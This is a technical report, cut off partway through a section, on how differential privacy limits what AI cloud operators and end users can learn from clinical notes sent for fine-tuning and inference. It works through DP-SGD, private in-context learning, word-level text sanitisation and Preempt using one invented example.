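# Differential privacy for data sent to AI training and inference services: what the guarantee covers and what the cloud operator can still infer

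## The service, the operator and the meaning of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing with personal data. A procedure that meets it uses enough random noise that one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a bounded factor. The idea dates from 2006. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have since used it in data analytics.

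Differential privacy is now also used with cloud AI services. A developer, meaning here any person or company that sends data or a model to such a service, can add noise to its prompts or training data before they leave its own machines. It can then state the strength of the protection as a privacy level, epsilon (ε), where a smaller number means stronger protection. The operator, the company that runs the service and can read what its machines process, receives only the noised data.

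That number clearly puts some limit on what the operator can learn from the text it receives. It is less clear whether the limit holds for a model that the operator trains on that text, or for the answers the model later gives. It is also unclear whether a privacy level set on the inputs restricts what the operator learns about the developer's data as a whole, or about the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

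This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer holds 10,000 clinical notes of about 200 words each, five from each of 2,000 patients. It wants a cloud service to fine-tune a language model on them, which means training an existing model further on this small, specific collection, and then to run the model so that doctors can ask it questions. Some details in the notes concern a single patient, such as a name, a date of admission or a rare diagnosis. Others recur in hundreds of notes, such as the drug the clinic prescribes first for high blood pressure.

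### What the operator sees

How much the operator can read depends on the kind of service. The simplest is a closed model behind an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The operator owns the model and does not share its weights. The developer sends a prompt, such as a clinical note with a request to summarise it, and gets text back. The operator's machines process both the prompt and the reply in readable form, so the operator can read every note the developer sends.

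In hosted fine-tuning, the developer uploads all 10,000 notes at once as a training file. The operator trains the model on its own machines and keeps the new weights there, and every later prompt passes through those machines too. Operators also tend to keep the files longer. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and excludes both from its strictest privacy terms.

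A developer can also rent machines and run its own model on them. The operator then supplies the processors, memory and disks, and ordinarily has no reason to read the data on them. But whoever controls the hardware can in principle read its memory, unless the developer uses confidential computing, where the hardware encrypts its memory and gives the customer proof of which software is running. The developer also has its own weights to protect in this arrangement, and they may be worth more to a competitor than the notes.

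Which company is the operator can depend on how the customer accesses the model. Customers who call Anthropic's Claude models directly deal with Anthropic, but Amazon is the data processor for those who use them through its Bedrock service, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### What operators promised in 2026

Operators restrict their own use of customer data by contract and policy. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in. By default, it logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers with prior approval can have zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company then keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request.

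Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for most of its models, but in June 2026 it stopped offering it as standard for the strongest ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that prompts and outputs from these models were kept for 30 days on every platform from 9 June. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

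Both companies then looked for a way to watch for patterns without holding the data themselves. In August OpenAI previewed a system that runs automated checks on content in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar design in September and released it in public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that only automated monitoring systems on the provider's side can read the conversations under this design, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review them.

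These promises have exceptions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* allowed the company to keep a flagged session for up to two years even under zero retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. It can also keep encrypted intermediate data from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests.

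Customers reacted badly to the 30-day rule. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies who described "an almost allergic reaction". A month after the rule took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses pay for AI twice, once with money and again with the proprietary knowledge they must reveal to make it useful. OpenAI and Anthropic state that they do not train on enterprise data. Some companies have nonetheless moved towards open models on machines they control, although this takes more work and the models are sometimes weaker.

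All of these arrangements take effect after readable text has reached the operator's machines. Zero retention shortens the time the text spends there, and customer-held storage changes who keeps the copy, but in both cases the model still processes the original words, and the customer relies on the operator to do as it said. The policy changed in June and can change again. If the developer adds noise before upload, the operator never has the original. The protection then depends on the noising procedure and the developer's own software, and it survives a change of policy, a dishonest employee or a break-in at the operator. The drawback is that the model also has to work from the noised text.

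### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure, for instance a program that replaces words in a note at random. Let D and D′ be neighbouring inputs, meaning two inputs that differ in exactly one protected unit. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the procedure, run on D, gives an output in S. When δ = 0, the two inputs produce every output with equal probability at ε = 0, so the output carries no information about the unit in which they differ, while at ε = 1 one input may make an output up to about 2.7 times as likely as the other does. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, so it limits how strongly an output can favor either input.

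Delta (δ) is a small additive amount by which the output probabilities may exceed that bound. Suppose a program publishes each patient's five notes in full with probability 1/2,000 and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2,000, yet on average it fully exposes one of the 2,000 patients. People who use DP therefore choose a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

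The protected unit, or privacy unit, is an easily overlooked part of the definition. If the unit is a word, neighbouring inputs differ in one word. If it is a note, they differ in one of the 10,000 notes, and if it is a patient, they differ in all five notes of one patient. The formula is the same in each case, but the protection is very different. Two guarantees with equal ε and δ but different units are therefore not directly comparable, as Near and Darais (2023) point out in NIST's public-comment draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), was published in March 2025 and is the US reference for interpreting such claims.

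The word "differ" creates a smaller ambiguity. Some definitions compare a dataset with the same dataset minus one record, and others swap one record for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the first convention may have ε = 2 under the second.

DP is a property of the noising procedure. Nobody can tell from a single noised note whether it is differentially private, because the definition concerns the probabilities of all possible outputs. To check a DP claim, a developer has to examine the noising program and its source of randomness.

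### Randomised response and the odds reading

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, is the easiest procedure to check by hand. Suppose the developer wants to send a yes-or-no answer for each patient on whether the record shows a diagnosis of depression. Before each answer leaves, a program randomly decides whether to reverse it. The program sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise sends the opposite.

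Now the operator receives a "yes". A patient with the diagnosis produces that answer 73% of the time and a patient without it 27% of the time. The first figure is 2.7 times the second, which is e^1, the largest ratio the definition allows.

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees new evidence multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, and DP caps that ratio at e^ε. If the operator starts with a 1% belief that a certain patient has the diagnosis, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, a belief of about 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981 to 99, a belief of about 97%.

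| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Chance that randomised response sends the truth | Highest belief from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These beliefs are upper limits that hold even against an operator who already knows every other patient's record, although rare outputs can push the operator's belief above them when δ is greater than zero. A real operator, with less knowledge and a cruder method, may learn much less. With a large ε, the mathematics no longer rules out a successful attack, but it does not prove that one will succeed either, so the developer has to rely on experiments.

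The table also helps in judging sales claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. DP limits how far the odds can move. At ε = 0.1 the limit is tight enough that re-identification from the output is unlikely to succeed, but at ε = 8 a vendor has no grounds for calling it impossible.

### Central and local noise

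The accuracy lost at a given ε can vary greatly depending on who adds the noise. In central DP, one party holds all the raw records, computes a result and adds noise before releasing it. This needs the least noise for a given ε, according to NIST's blog series on differential privacy, but everyone must trust that party. People often want DP because they distrust whoever collects the data. In local DP, each owner adds noise to their data before sending it, so the receiver never holds the raw data. According to *The Local Model*, published by the open-source DP project OpenDP, this also protects data intercepted in transit, though the combined results may be less accurate.

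In the running example, suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients have the depression diagnosis, and the operator should learn that total at ε = 1. With randomised response, the operator receives about 630 yeses, of which about 146 come from patients who have the diagnosis and 484 from patients who do not. It knows that patients with the diagnosis answer yes 73% of the time and the others 27%, so it can estimate the total as 200, with a typical error of about 45 patients. If a trusted party instead counted the true records and added one random number to the total, the typical error at the same ε would be about 1.4 patients. One patient can change the count by at most one, and a single random number large enough to hide that change is small compared with 200.

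Central DP run by the operator does not protect a developer who distrusts the operator, since the operator would hold all 10,000 raw notes before adding any noise. Local DP does, but its strict form is hard to apply to text because any two possible items count as neighbours. A noised version of one patient's note must be almost as likely to have come from any other 200 words, so little of clinical value would survive at a small ε. Many text methods therefore protect single words or use metric DP, a weaker variant whose bound loosens as the distance between two inputs grows, by a chosen measure.

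### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Three rules govern what happens to ε after the noise is added. The most useful to the developer is post-processing, under which any computation on a DP output keeps the same guarantee if it does not use the raw data again. Such a computation cannot make two inputs easier to distinguish than the output already does. The operator can translate the noised notes, sort them, combine them with a leaked insurance database or run computations on them for ten years, and ε does not change. This rule is the basis for the hope that a guarantee on the inputs also covers a model trained on them.

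Under composition, privacy losses add up when the same data passes through several DP procedures, because the probabilities of independent draws multiply and e^ε times e^ε is e^2ε. If a doctor's software noises the same note afresh for each of twenty-one prompts, at ε = 1 each time, the operator holds twenty-one versions with a total of ε = 21. For the yes-or-no diagnosis, a single noised answer is right 73% of the time, but the majority among twenty-one independent answers is right about 99% of the time. The developer can avoid this by noising the note once, storing the result and sending the same copy each time, which adds no privacy loss under the post-processing rule. If a procedure must run many times with fresh noise, a tighter calculation that allows a small δ gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, as long as each run has a small ε.

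Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record implies a guarantee of kε for k records. Two datasets that differ in k records are k single-record changes apart, and each change multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Suppose the developer adds noise to the notes at ε = 1 per note, and every patient has five notes. The guarantee per patient is then ε = 5, so an operator's 1% belief about something that all five notes reflect could rise to 60%, whereas ε = 1 per patient would limit it to 2.7%. Any δ grows faster than ε, in this case by a factor of about 86.

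When the unit is a word, the conversion to a per-patient guarantee gives a bound too large to be useful. A patient's five notes contain about 1,000 words, so ε = 1 per word becomes ε = 1,000 per patient, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to e^1,000. Word-level noise may still be hard for an attacker to undo. But an advertised ε = 1 per word is a far weaker guarantee than ε = 5 per patient, and a developer who compares only the two numbers will choose the wrong one.

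### What the guarantee leaves out

In the draft guidelines, Near and Darais explain that differential privacy promises about the same outcome from an analysis whether or not you contribute your data. Any harm that follows from the analysis could therefore have happened without your data. The promise concerns only the effect of taking part, so it does not guarantee several things that people tend to expect from the word "privacy".

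DP by itself does not protect raw data that leaks outside the DP mechanism, such as during collection or storage. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw records completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset. If an engineer at the clinic pastes one original note into a prompt to test the system, the ε on the other 9,999 notes does not protect that patient.

DP also does not hide what is true of people in general. Suppose the noised notes still show that patients on a common blood-pressure drug often develop a dry cough. If the operator knows from elsewhere that a particular woman takes the drug, it can guess that she coughs. It could have made nearly the same guess from the other patients' notes without her five, so this is not a loss of privacy under DP, even if she would consider it one. A note about a hereditary disease in her sister's file also concerns her, but it is not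 treated as hers under a guarantee whose unit is one patient's notes.

The same reasoning applies to the clinic itself. Its prescribing habits, mix of patients and template wording appear in hundreds or thousands of notes, so they remain just as visible when any one patient is removed. Group privacy gives a formal limit, but at ε = 1 per patient the bound for all 2,000 patients is e^2,000, which is too large to be useful. The proprietary knowledge that Nadella told companies to guard is largely of this kind, so a developer could give every patient a strong guarantee and still reveal to the operator much of what makes its data valuable.

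## Where the noise is added and whom it protects

DP protects a patient only against people who see the output of the noising procedure but not its input. Two developers who add noise at different points can therefore both report ε = 2 while protecting their patients from different people.

Noise can enter at three points. The developer can add noise to its notes on its own machines before uploading them. The operator can receive the original notes and add noise while training a model on them. Or a program can add noise to the answers just before they reach the end users (the doctors in the running example).

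### Noise before upload

If the clinic adds noise to its notes before upload, the operator sees only the noisy version. Under the post-processing rule, the same ε also limits what anyone further along can learn from that version, such as the doctors, a thief who copies the operator's disks or a company that later buys the model. The guarantee does not protect against people inside the clinic who can open the original notes.

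This placement protects against the most people but reduces accuracy the most, so many methods protect only single words. The doctors' later prompts also need noise, because otherwise the operator can read any new patient's note in them.

### Noise during training

Developers who train with DP mostly use DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which dates in its usual form from 2016. Ordinary training computes a gradient from a small batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the model predicts those examples better. One unusual note can change the weights enough for the model to repeat its contents later.

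DP-SGD limits that pull. At each step the program picks its batch at random, for instance by giving each of the 10,000 notes a 1-in-20 chance of taking part, so that a batch holds about 500 notes. It computes a separate gradient for every note in the batch and measures its length. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction, which is called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every number in the sum, and uses the result to change the weights:

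update = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ), where the noise on each weight has standard deviation σC

Here gᵢ is the gradient of note i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the expected batch size, and σ is the noise multiplier.

Suppose C = 1 and σ = 1. A note about a very rare disease might produce a gradient of length 12, which clipping cuts to 1. The noise in any one direction is typically about 1, so it can mask the largest change a single note can make. But if 300 notes in the batch all push the model towards the clinic's usual blood-pressure drug, their clipped gradients can add up to 300, and the noise barely affects the total. The model can therefore learn the clinic's habits while learning very little from any one note.

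Training takes thousands of such steps, and each one reduces privacy a little. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from σ, the number of steps, the chance that a note is included in a batch and the chosen δ. Choosing batches at random lowers the total because an observer cannot tell whether a given note was used in a given step, so the benefit disappears if the observer can see which notes are in each batch.

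The privacy unit depends on what the program clips. Clipping each note's gradient gives a guarantee per note. To protect a patient, the program has to combine the gradients of that patient's five notes and clip the combined gradient.

The privacy accounting assumes an observer who sees every noised update, so the guarantee also holds against someone who gets only the finished model. It does not hold against the party that runs the training program. In hosted fine-tuning that party is the operator, which has the original file and doesn't need to attack the model to learn what the file contains. The developer also has to trust the operator to clip the gradients and add the noise.

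If the clinic instead runs DP-SGD on its own machines and then pays the operator to host the finished model, the operator receives only the model, so the guarantee protects the training notes from the operator. The operator can still read the questions that doctors send to the model.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. *VaultGemma*, the model's technical report (VaultGemma Team, 2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word pieces in which language models process text.

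Google trained the model in 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise multiplier was only 0.61, meaning that the standard deviation of the noise was 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute to the summed gradient. The guarantee is still strong because the training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of being in any one batch.

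In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They add that a per-user guarantee would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom.

A 1,024-token sequence would hold nearly four of the clinic's 200-word notes. If one patient's five notes fell into five different sequences, then under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence would weaken to ε = 10 for that patient.

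The VaultGemma Team also tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected none, whereas every version of Gemma trained without DP showed some. However, training with DP made the model less accurate. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for a Gemma model of the same size trained without DP. Google puts its overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

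VaultGemma's DP guarantee protects the people who wrote or appear in the training text from anyone who downloads the model. It did not limit what Google could read, since Google held all 13 trillion tokens. A DP guarantee on a fine-tuned model covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorised someone's address from the web, fine-tuning it with DP does not remove the address.

Google has since built a training system that keeps the raw data even from the party running the job. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers whose protected hardware can decrypt it only for programs listed in a public log. Outsiders can inspect those programs and check the DP guarantee. The party running the job can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so the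 privacy accounting cannot include the benefit of random batches. Google uses the system for its phone keyboard, and the models it has trained this way have at most 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

### Noise on the answers

A developer can also adapt a model without training it, by putting a few worked examples in front of each question. This is called in-context learning, and it works with closed models, whose weights the developer cannot change. The examples can leak to end users. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues found in *How to prompt LLMs with private data?* that a model is much more confident about an input that already appears in its prompt, so an attacker can use this confidence to guess which records the prompt contains.

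Most DP methods for in-context learning rely on a noisy vote. Suppose the clinic wants to use the model to check whether a new note describes an emergency, and has 400 old notes that doctors have labelled. It builds 100 prompts, each containing the new note and a different four of the old ones, and sends them to the operator. If 83 answers are "yes" and 17 are "no", the clinic's software adds a few votes' worth of noise to each count and releases the answer with the higher noisy count. Changing one old note affects only one prompt, so it changes at most one vote. The noise hides that change but would rarely reverse a result of 83 to 17.

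A doctor who sees only the released answer learns almost nothing about any one old note. But the operator has received all 400 old notes in readable form, along with 100 copies of the new one.

### A test of who sees what

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, November 2024) examines what the operator can read when closed models are adapted to private data with four DP methods. All four methods limit what end users can learn about the training records.

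- DP-ICL holds a noisy vote like the one above for every question. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer can answer only a limited number of questions at a given ε.
- PromptPATE uses the vote to label public texts, then puts the best of these into one fixed prompt. That prompt can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss.
- DP-FewShotGen writes artificial examples one token at a time. It picks each token by a noisy vote among prompts that contain different private records.
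- DP-OPT writes the whole prompt on an open model that the developer runs itself, adds the noise there, and sends only the finished prompt to the closed model.

Hanke and colleagues compared these methods with DP-SGD on an open model that the developer runs itself.

| Method | Does the operator see the training records? | Does the operator see end users' questions? | Does DP protect the training records from end users? |
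|---|---|---|---|
| DP-ICL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PromptPATE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DP-FewShotGen using only the closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DP-FewShotGen with a local open model | Only as noised examples | Yes | Yes |
| DP-OPT | Only as a noised prompt | Yes | Yes |
| DP-SGD on a local open model | No | No | Yes |

All four methods revealed the end users' questions to the operator, and three of them, in their basic form, also revealed large parts of the training data. DP-OPT revealed less of that data, although at a large ε its prompts may still contain text close to the private records. It also needs a capable open model on the developer's own machines, and a developer who has one could tune it with DP-SGD and not use the operator at all.

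The designers of these methods set out to protect the training records from end users, so these findings do not mean that the methods are faulty. Duan and colleagues, who created PromptPATE, left protection against malicious providers to future work. Two of them, Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch, also co-wrote the paper with Hanke.

Hanke and colleagues also compared accuracy and cost. In one test, models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with ε = 8. DP-ICL on the closed model GPT-4 Turbo was right 95.9% of the time, and Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights, was right 96.0% of the time after tuning with DP-SGD. Answering 10,000 questions cost $138 with the closed model and $0.78 with the open one. Tuning the open model cost another $27.60, so it became cheaper overall after about 2,000 questions.

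The gap was wider on other tasks. Summarizing 10,000 conversations with DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo cost $3,419, because it ran a large set of prompts for every summary. An open Mixtral model cost $68, including tuning, and its summaries overlapped more with human-written ones.

But PromptPATE on Claude 2.1 averaged 84.5% over four classification tasks with ε below 0.3, which is far stronger protection than the ε = 8 at which Llama 3 averaged 90.2%. Claude was more accurate than Llama 3 on one of the tasks. DP-ICL scored only 16% on a task with six categories, partly because GPT-4 Turbo's interface returned too few of the model's candidate answers.

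The term "local model" can also mislead, because the cost estimates use the price of a rented cloud processor, 0.69 dollars an hour. A clinic that rents such a machine must trust its operator too, so the "No" entries in the table hold in full only if the clinic controls the hardware itself or uses confidential computing.

### What has changed since 2024

Researchers have made in-context learning with DP much more accurate. In *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025) choose the private examples most similar to each question instead of random ones, and stop using a record once its own privacy budget runs out. Their method beat DP-ICL on every benchmark they tried. In *Private PoEtry*, Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) give the model one private example at a time and combine the probabilities it assigns to each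 possible answer, which keeps more information than a vote would. Their method raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average over earlier methods.

Both methods still limit only what the answers reveal. If the model belongs to an outside operator, the operator receives the examples, as it did in 2024. Choosing the most similar examples may even send the operator the most relevant records.

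Protecting the private data from end users also remains difficult. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted a unique string among the private examples in about half of their runs, then tried to tell from the noised results whether it was there. They tested several models, including GPT-4.1, and succeeded more often as ε rose. They concluded that existing methods either leak the private data or lose much of their accuracy.

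Another group of methods, which the 2024 comparison did not include, uses a closed model without sending it any original records. The best known is Private Evolution. *MAPLE* (2026) describes its first step: the developer asks the closed model for artificial texts, using a prompt that contains none of the developer's data. The clinic would then match each real note to the closest artificial one, count the matches for each artificial note and add noise to the counts. It would ask the model to paraphrase the artificial notes with the highest counts, and then repeat the process.

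Private data enters only at the matching step, according to *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025). If the clinic does the matching on its own machines, the operator learns only which artificial notes the clinic kept, and DP covers that choice. The method works less well when the real notes are unlike anything the model writes unprompted, because it then needs more rounds and each round adds to the privacy loss.

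Hanke and colleagues knew of no method with a formal privacy guarantee for end users' questions. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a question before upload and hides it among invented ones, but it offers only metric DP, which is weaker than standard DP. *SpliTEE* (2026) has the same goal and combines DP with protected hardware on the operator's side.

### Do better closed models change the result?

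The closed models in the 2024 comparison are now old, so its accuracy and price figures may be out of date. Hanke and colleagues write that their budget kept them from testing more models. The test that produced 95.9% against 96.0% was also easy. GPT-3 Davinci, an older model, scored 92.4% on it without any examples, so the similar scores do not show that a small open model would match a current closed one on hard clinical questions. For a difficult task, a clinic might reasonably find a closed model worth its price.

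The privacy findings do not depend on how good the model is, because the operator's machines process the prompt either way. A model that does a task well without examples may give the clinic less reason to send its old notes, but the doctor's question would still contain the new patient's note.

### Who is protected in each case

The table below covers only the training notes. The operator can also read the doctors' questions whenever it runs the model, unless the developer adds noise to them before upload or the hardware hides them from the operator.

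| Where the noise enters | Parties covered | Parties not covered |
|---|---|---|
| In the notes, before upload | The operator, end users and anyone who obtains the model | The developer's own staff who can open the originals |
| In training that the operator runs | End users and anyone who obtains the model | The operator |
| In training that the developer runs on its own machines | End users and anyone who obtains the model, including an operator that later hosts it | The developer's own staff who can open the originals |
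| In the answers | End users who see only the answers | The operator, if its model reads the original examples |

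## Adding noise to prompts and documents before they are sent

A clinic that adds noise before upload has to alter each note so that it reveals little about the patient but a language model can still use it. Current methods either weaken the differential privacy guarantee or apply it only to parts of the text.

### Why ordinary local DP destroys text

Randomised response can be applied to words as well as to yes-or-no answers. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The program keeps the true word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 49,999) and otherwise sends one of the other words at random. At ε = 1 it keeps the true word about 0.005% of the time, so only about one in ninety 200-word notes would keep any of its original words. The probability reaches one half only near ε = 10.8. About half the words in the note are then still random, yet seeing a word can change the operator's odds between two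 candidates for the original by a factor of almost 50,000.

No program that satisfies local DP can do better on average. The probability that "fever" stays "fever" is at most e^ε times the probability that "cough" becomes "fever", and the same bound holds for every other word in the vocabulary. The probabilities of everything "cough" can become add up to 1, so the average chance that a word stays unchanged is at most e^ε/50,000, again about 0.005% at ε = 1.

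Local DP is strict because it treats any two words as neighbours. Some text methods get around this by shortening the list of words the program may choose from, and others by weakening the guarantee for words that are far apart in meaning.

### Metric DP

Metric DP, which Chatzikokolakis and colleagues set out in 2013, lets the protection vary with the distance between two inputs. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε for a distance d if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of outputs,

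Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Ordinary local DP is the special case of metric DP in which any two different inputs are at distance 1. Metric DP suits data such as locations. An app can report a random point near the user's true position, so the receiver learns the neighbourhood but not the house.

For words, the distance usually comes from embeddings, the lists of several hundred or more numbers that represent words in a language model. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings, so "bronchitis" is close to "pneumonia" and far from "fracture". Under metric DP, the operator may be unable to tell which lung disease a note mentioned, but it can still see that the patient has one.

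The protection weakens quickly with distance. At ε = 10, the probabilities of an output for two words at distance 5 may differ by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the guarantee places no practical limit on how well an observer can tell the two words apart.

The meaning of ε also depends on the scale of the distances. Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, warn that ε values under metric DP cannot be compared with those under ordinary DP. The same ε can also mean heavy noise with one set of embeddings and light noise with another.

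### Noise on a word's embedding

The best-known method of this kind is one that Feyisetan and colleagues published in 2020. It takes one word at a time and sends one word in its place:

1. The program looks up the word's embedding, a list of n numbers.
2. It draws a random direction in n-dimensional space and a random length, which averages n/ε.
3. It adds this noise to the embedding. The result is a point that almost never matches a word exactly.
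4. It sends the word whose embedding is nearest to that point.

Carpentier and colleagues repeated the original experiments and found that the results depended heavily on the last step, the search for the nearest word. They added noise to each of about 320,000 words 1,000 times. With an exact search, the program returned the original word more than 99% of the time on average, at every ε from 25 upwards. With a faster, approximate search, it returned the original only about 11% of the time at ε = 25, close to the published results. Code released by the same institution uses an approximate search, though the 2020 paper does not mention one.

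The exact search returns the original word so often because the embeddings have 300 dimensions. At ε = 25 the noise has a length of about 12, but it is spread over all 300 dimensions, so it typically moves the point only about 0.7 towards any particular neighbouring word. For the search to return a neighbour 5 away, the point would have to move more than 2.5 towards it.

Both versions satisfy the same metric DP guarantee because the search uses only the noised point, which makes it post-processing. The same ε therefore covers a program that changes fewer than 1% of words and another that changes 89%. Developers have to run the program to find out what the operator will receive.

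Asghar and colleagues have since proposed a correction. After finding the nearest word, the program ranks all words by their distance from it and picks one at random, with a probability that falls steeply with rank. The nearest word is then picked about 63% of the time and its closest neighbour about 23%.

Carpentier and colleagues used this corrected version on a short text about an invented woman, Emily Carter. At ε = 100, her first name became "Rachel", but her street address and eight of the nine digits of her social security number survived. At ε = 35, the output was a jumble that included unprintable characters and characters from other alphabets.

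They also noised tokens instead of whole words, because a program that works on whole words cannot noise a word missing from its vocabulary. The missing words are often the rare names of people and places that most need protection.

### Choosing from similar words

Other methods skip the noisy point and draw the replacement word directly, using the exponential mechanism. The program scores each candidate word from 0 to 1 for how well it would replace the original, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(ε·score/2). Better replacements are more likely, but any candidate can be picked.

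SanText, from 2021, scores candidate replacements by their distance from the original word's embedding, which gives metric DP. CusText, from 2023, gives each word a short list of possible replacements, which makes the original word much more likely to be kept. With 20 candidates, even plain randomised response would keep the original word 51% of the time at ε = 3, compared with 0.04% for a vocabulary of 50,000.

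When replacements are drawn from lists of words, the guarantee holds only between words that share a list. If the list for "insulin" contains only drugs, the operator can infer from any replacement that the note named a drug.

Neither method uses the rest of the sentence. *Cape*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a program that also uses the word's context to score the candidates. A second problem arises when the candidates are the whole vocabulary. Suppose the best replacement scores 1 and 49,999 unsuitable words score 0. At ε = 10 the best word has 148 times the weight of any other, but its chance of being picked is only 0.3% because there are so many unsuitable words. The program in *Cape* greatly reduces this effect by dividing the vocabulary into groups before it draws a word.

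### Sending noised embeddings

A developer can also send the noised embeddings without converting them back into words. The developer then has to run the first part of the model, which takes the text as input, on its own machines. The operator receives lists of numbers and feeds them into the rest of the model.

In Split-and-Denoise, the developer adds metric DP noise to the embedding of each token and sends the result. The operator runs the remaining layers and returns the output. A small program on the developer's side then uses the original text and the noise to correct that output. DP-Forward adds noise to the embeddings of a whole text at once, so its guarantee covers the text rather than each word. A more recent method, Stained Glass Transform, learns to choose the noise based on the text.

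These methods avoid the damage caused by mapping a noised point back to a real word. But they work only if the operator shares the first part of its model and accepts numbers instead of text, which ordinary APIs for closed models do not allow. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also classifies DP-Forward and Split-and-Denoise as unable to generate text, which would rule out tasks such as summarising a note.

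### From one word to a whole note

With most of these methods, ε is given per word, so a 200-word note with ε = 3 per word has a total ε of 600. A total of ε = 1 for the same note would require ε = 0.005 per word.

With metric DP, the bound on total privacy loss also grows with the distance between words. If two notes differ in all 200 words, and corresponding words are an average distance of 5 apart, the exponent in the guarantee at ε = 3 is 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000.

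These totals apply to notes that have nothing in common. If two notes differ in only one word, such as the diagnosis, the limit for that word still applies. But a diagnosis usually affects several words in a note. A note about diabetes may also contain "insulin", "glucose", "metformin" and "diabetic", and the program adds noise to each separately. Ten such words bring the total to ε = 30, which is too high to usefully limit what the operator can infer.

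A program can save some of the privacy budget by choosing one replacement for a repeated word and using it throughout the note. It can do the same for related words only if it knows they are related. Adding noise to single characters puts even more terms in the sum of privacy losses.

The method replaces words one for one, so the operator sees the exact length of every note, and the guarantee covers only comparisons between texts of equal length.

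### Preempt

Much of a clinical note needs no protection, so adding noise to every word is unnecessary. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) describe a program of the same name, usually written Preempt, that changes only the sensitive items. They presented the final version of the paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The program runs on the user's own machine or on a server inside the user's organisation.

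Preempt uses a local model to find sensitive items and label them by type, such as name, age or card number. It then treats two kinds of item differently.

A model's answer usually depends only on the format of items such as names, card numbers and phone numbers, so Preempt encrypts them with a secret key in a way that preserves their format. A 16-digit card number becomes another 16-digit number, and a name becomes another name. When the reply comes back, Preempt finds and decrypts the substitutes, so the user sees the original values. It needs to store only the key.

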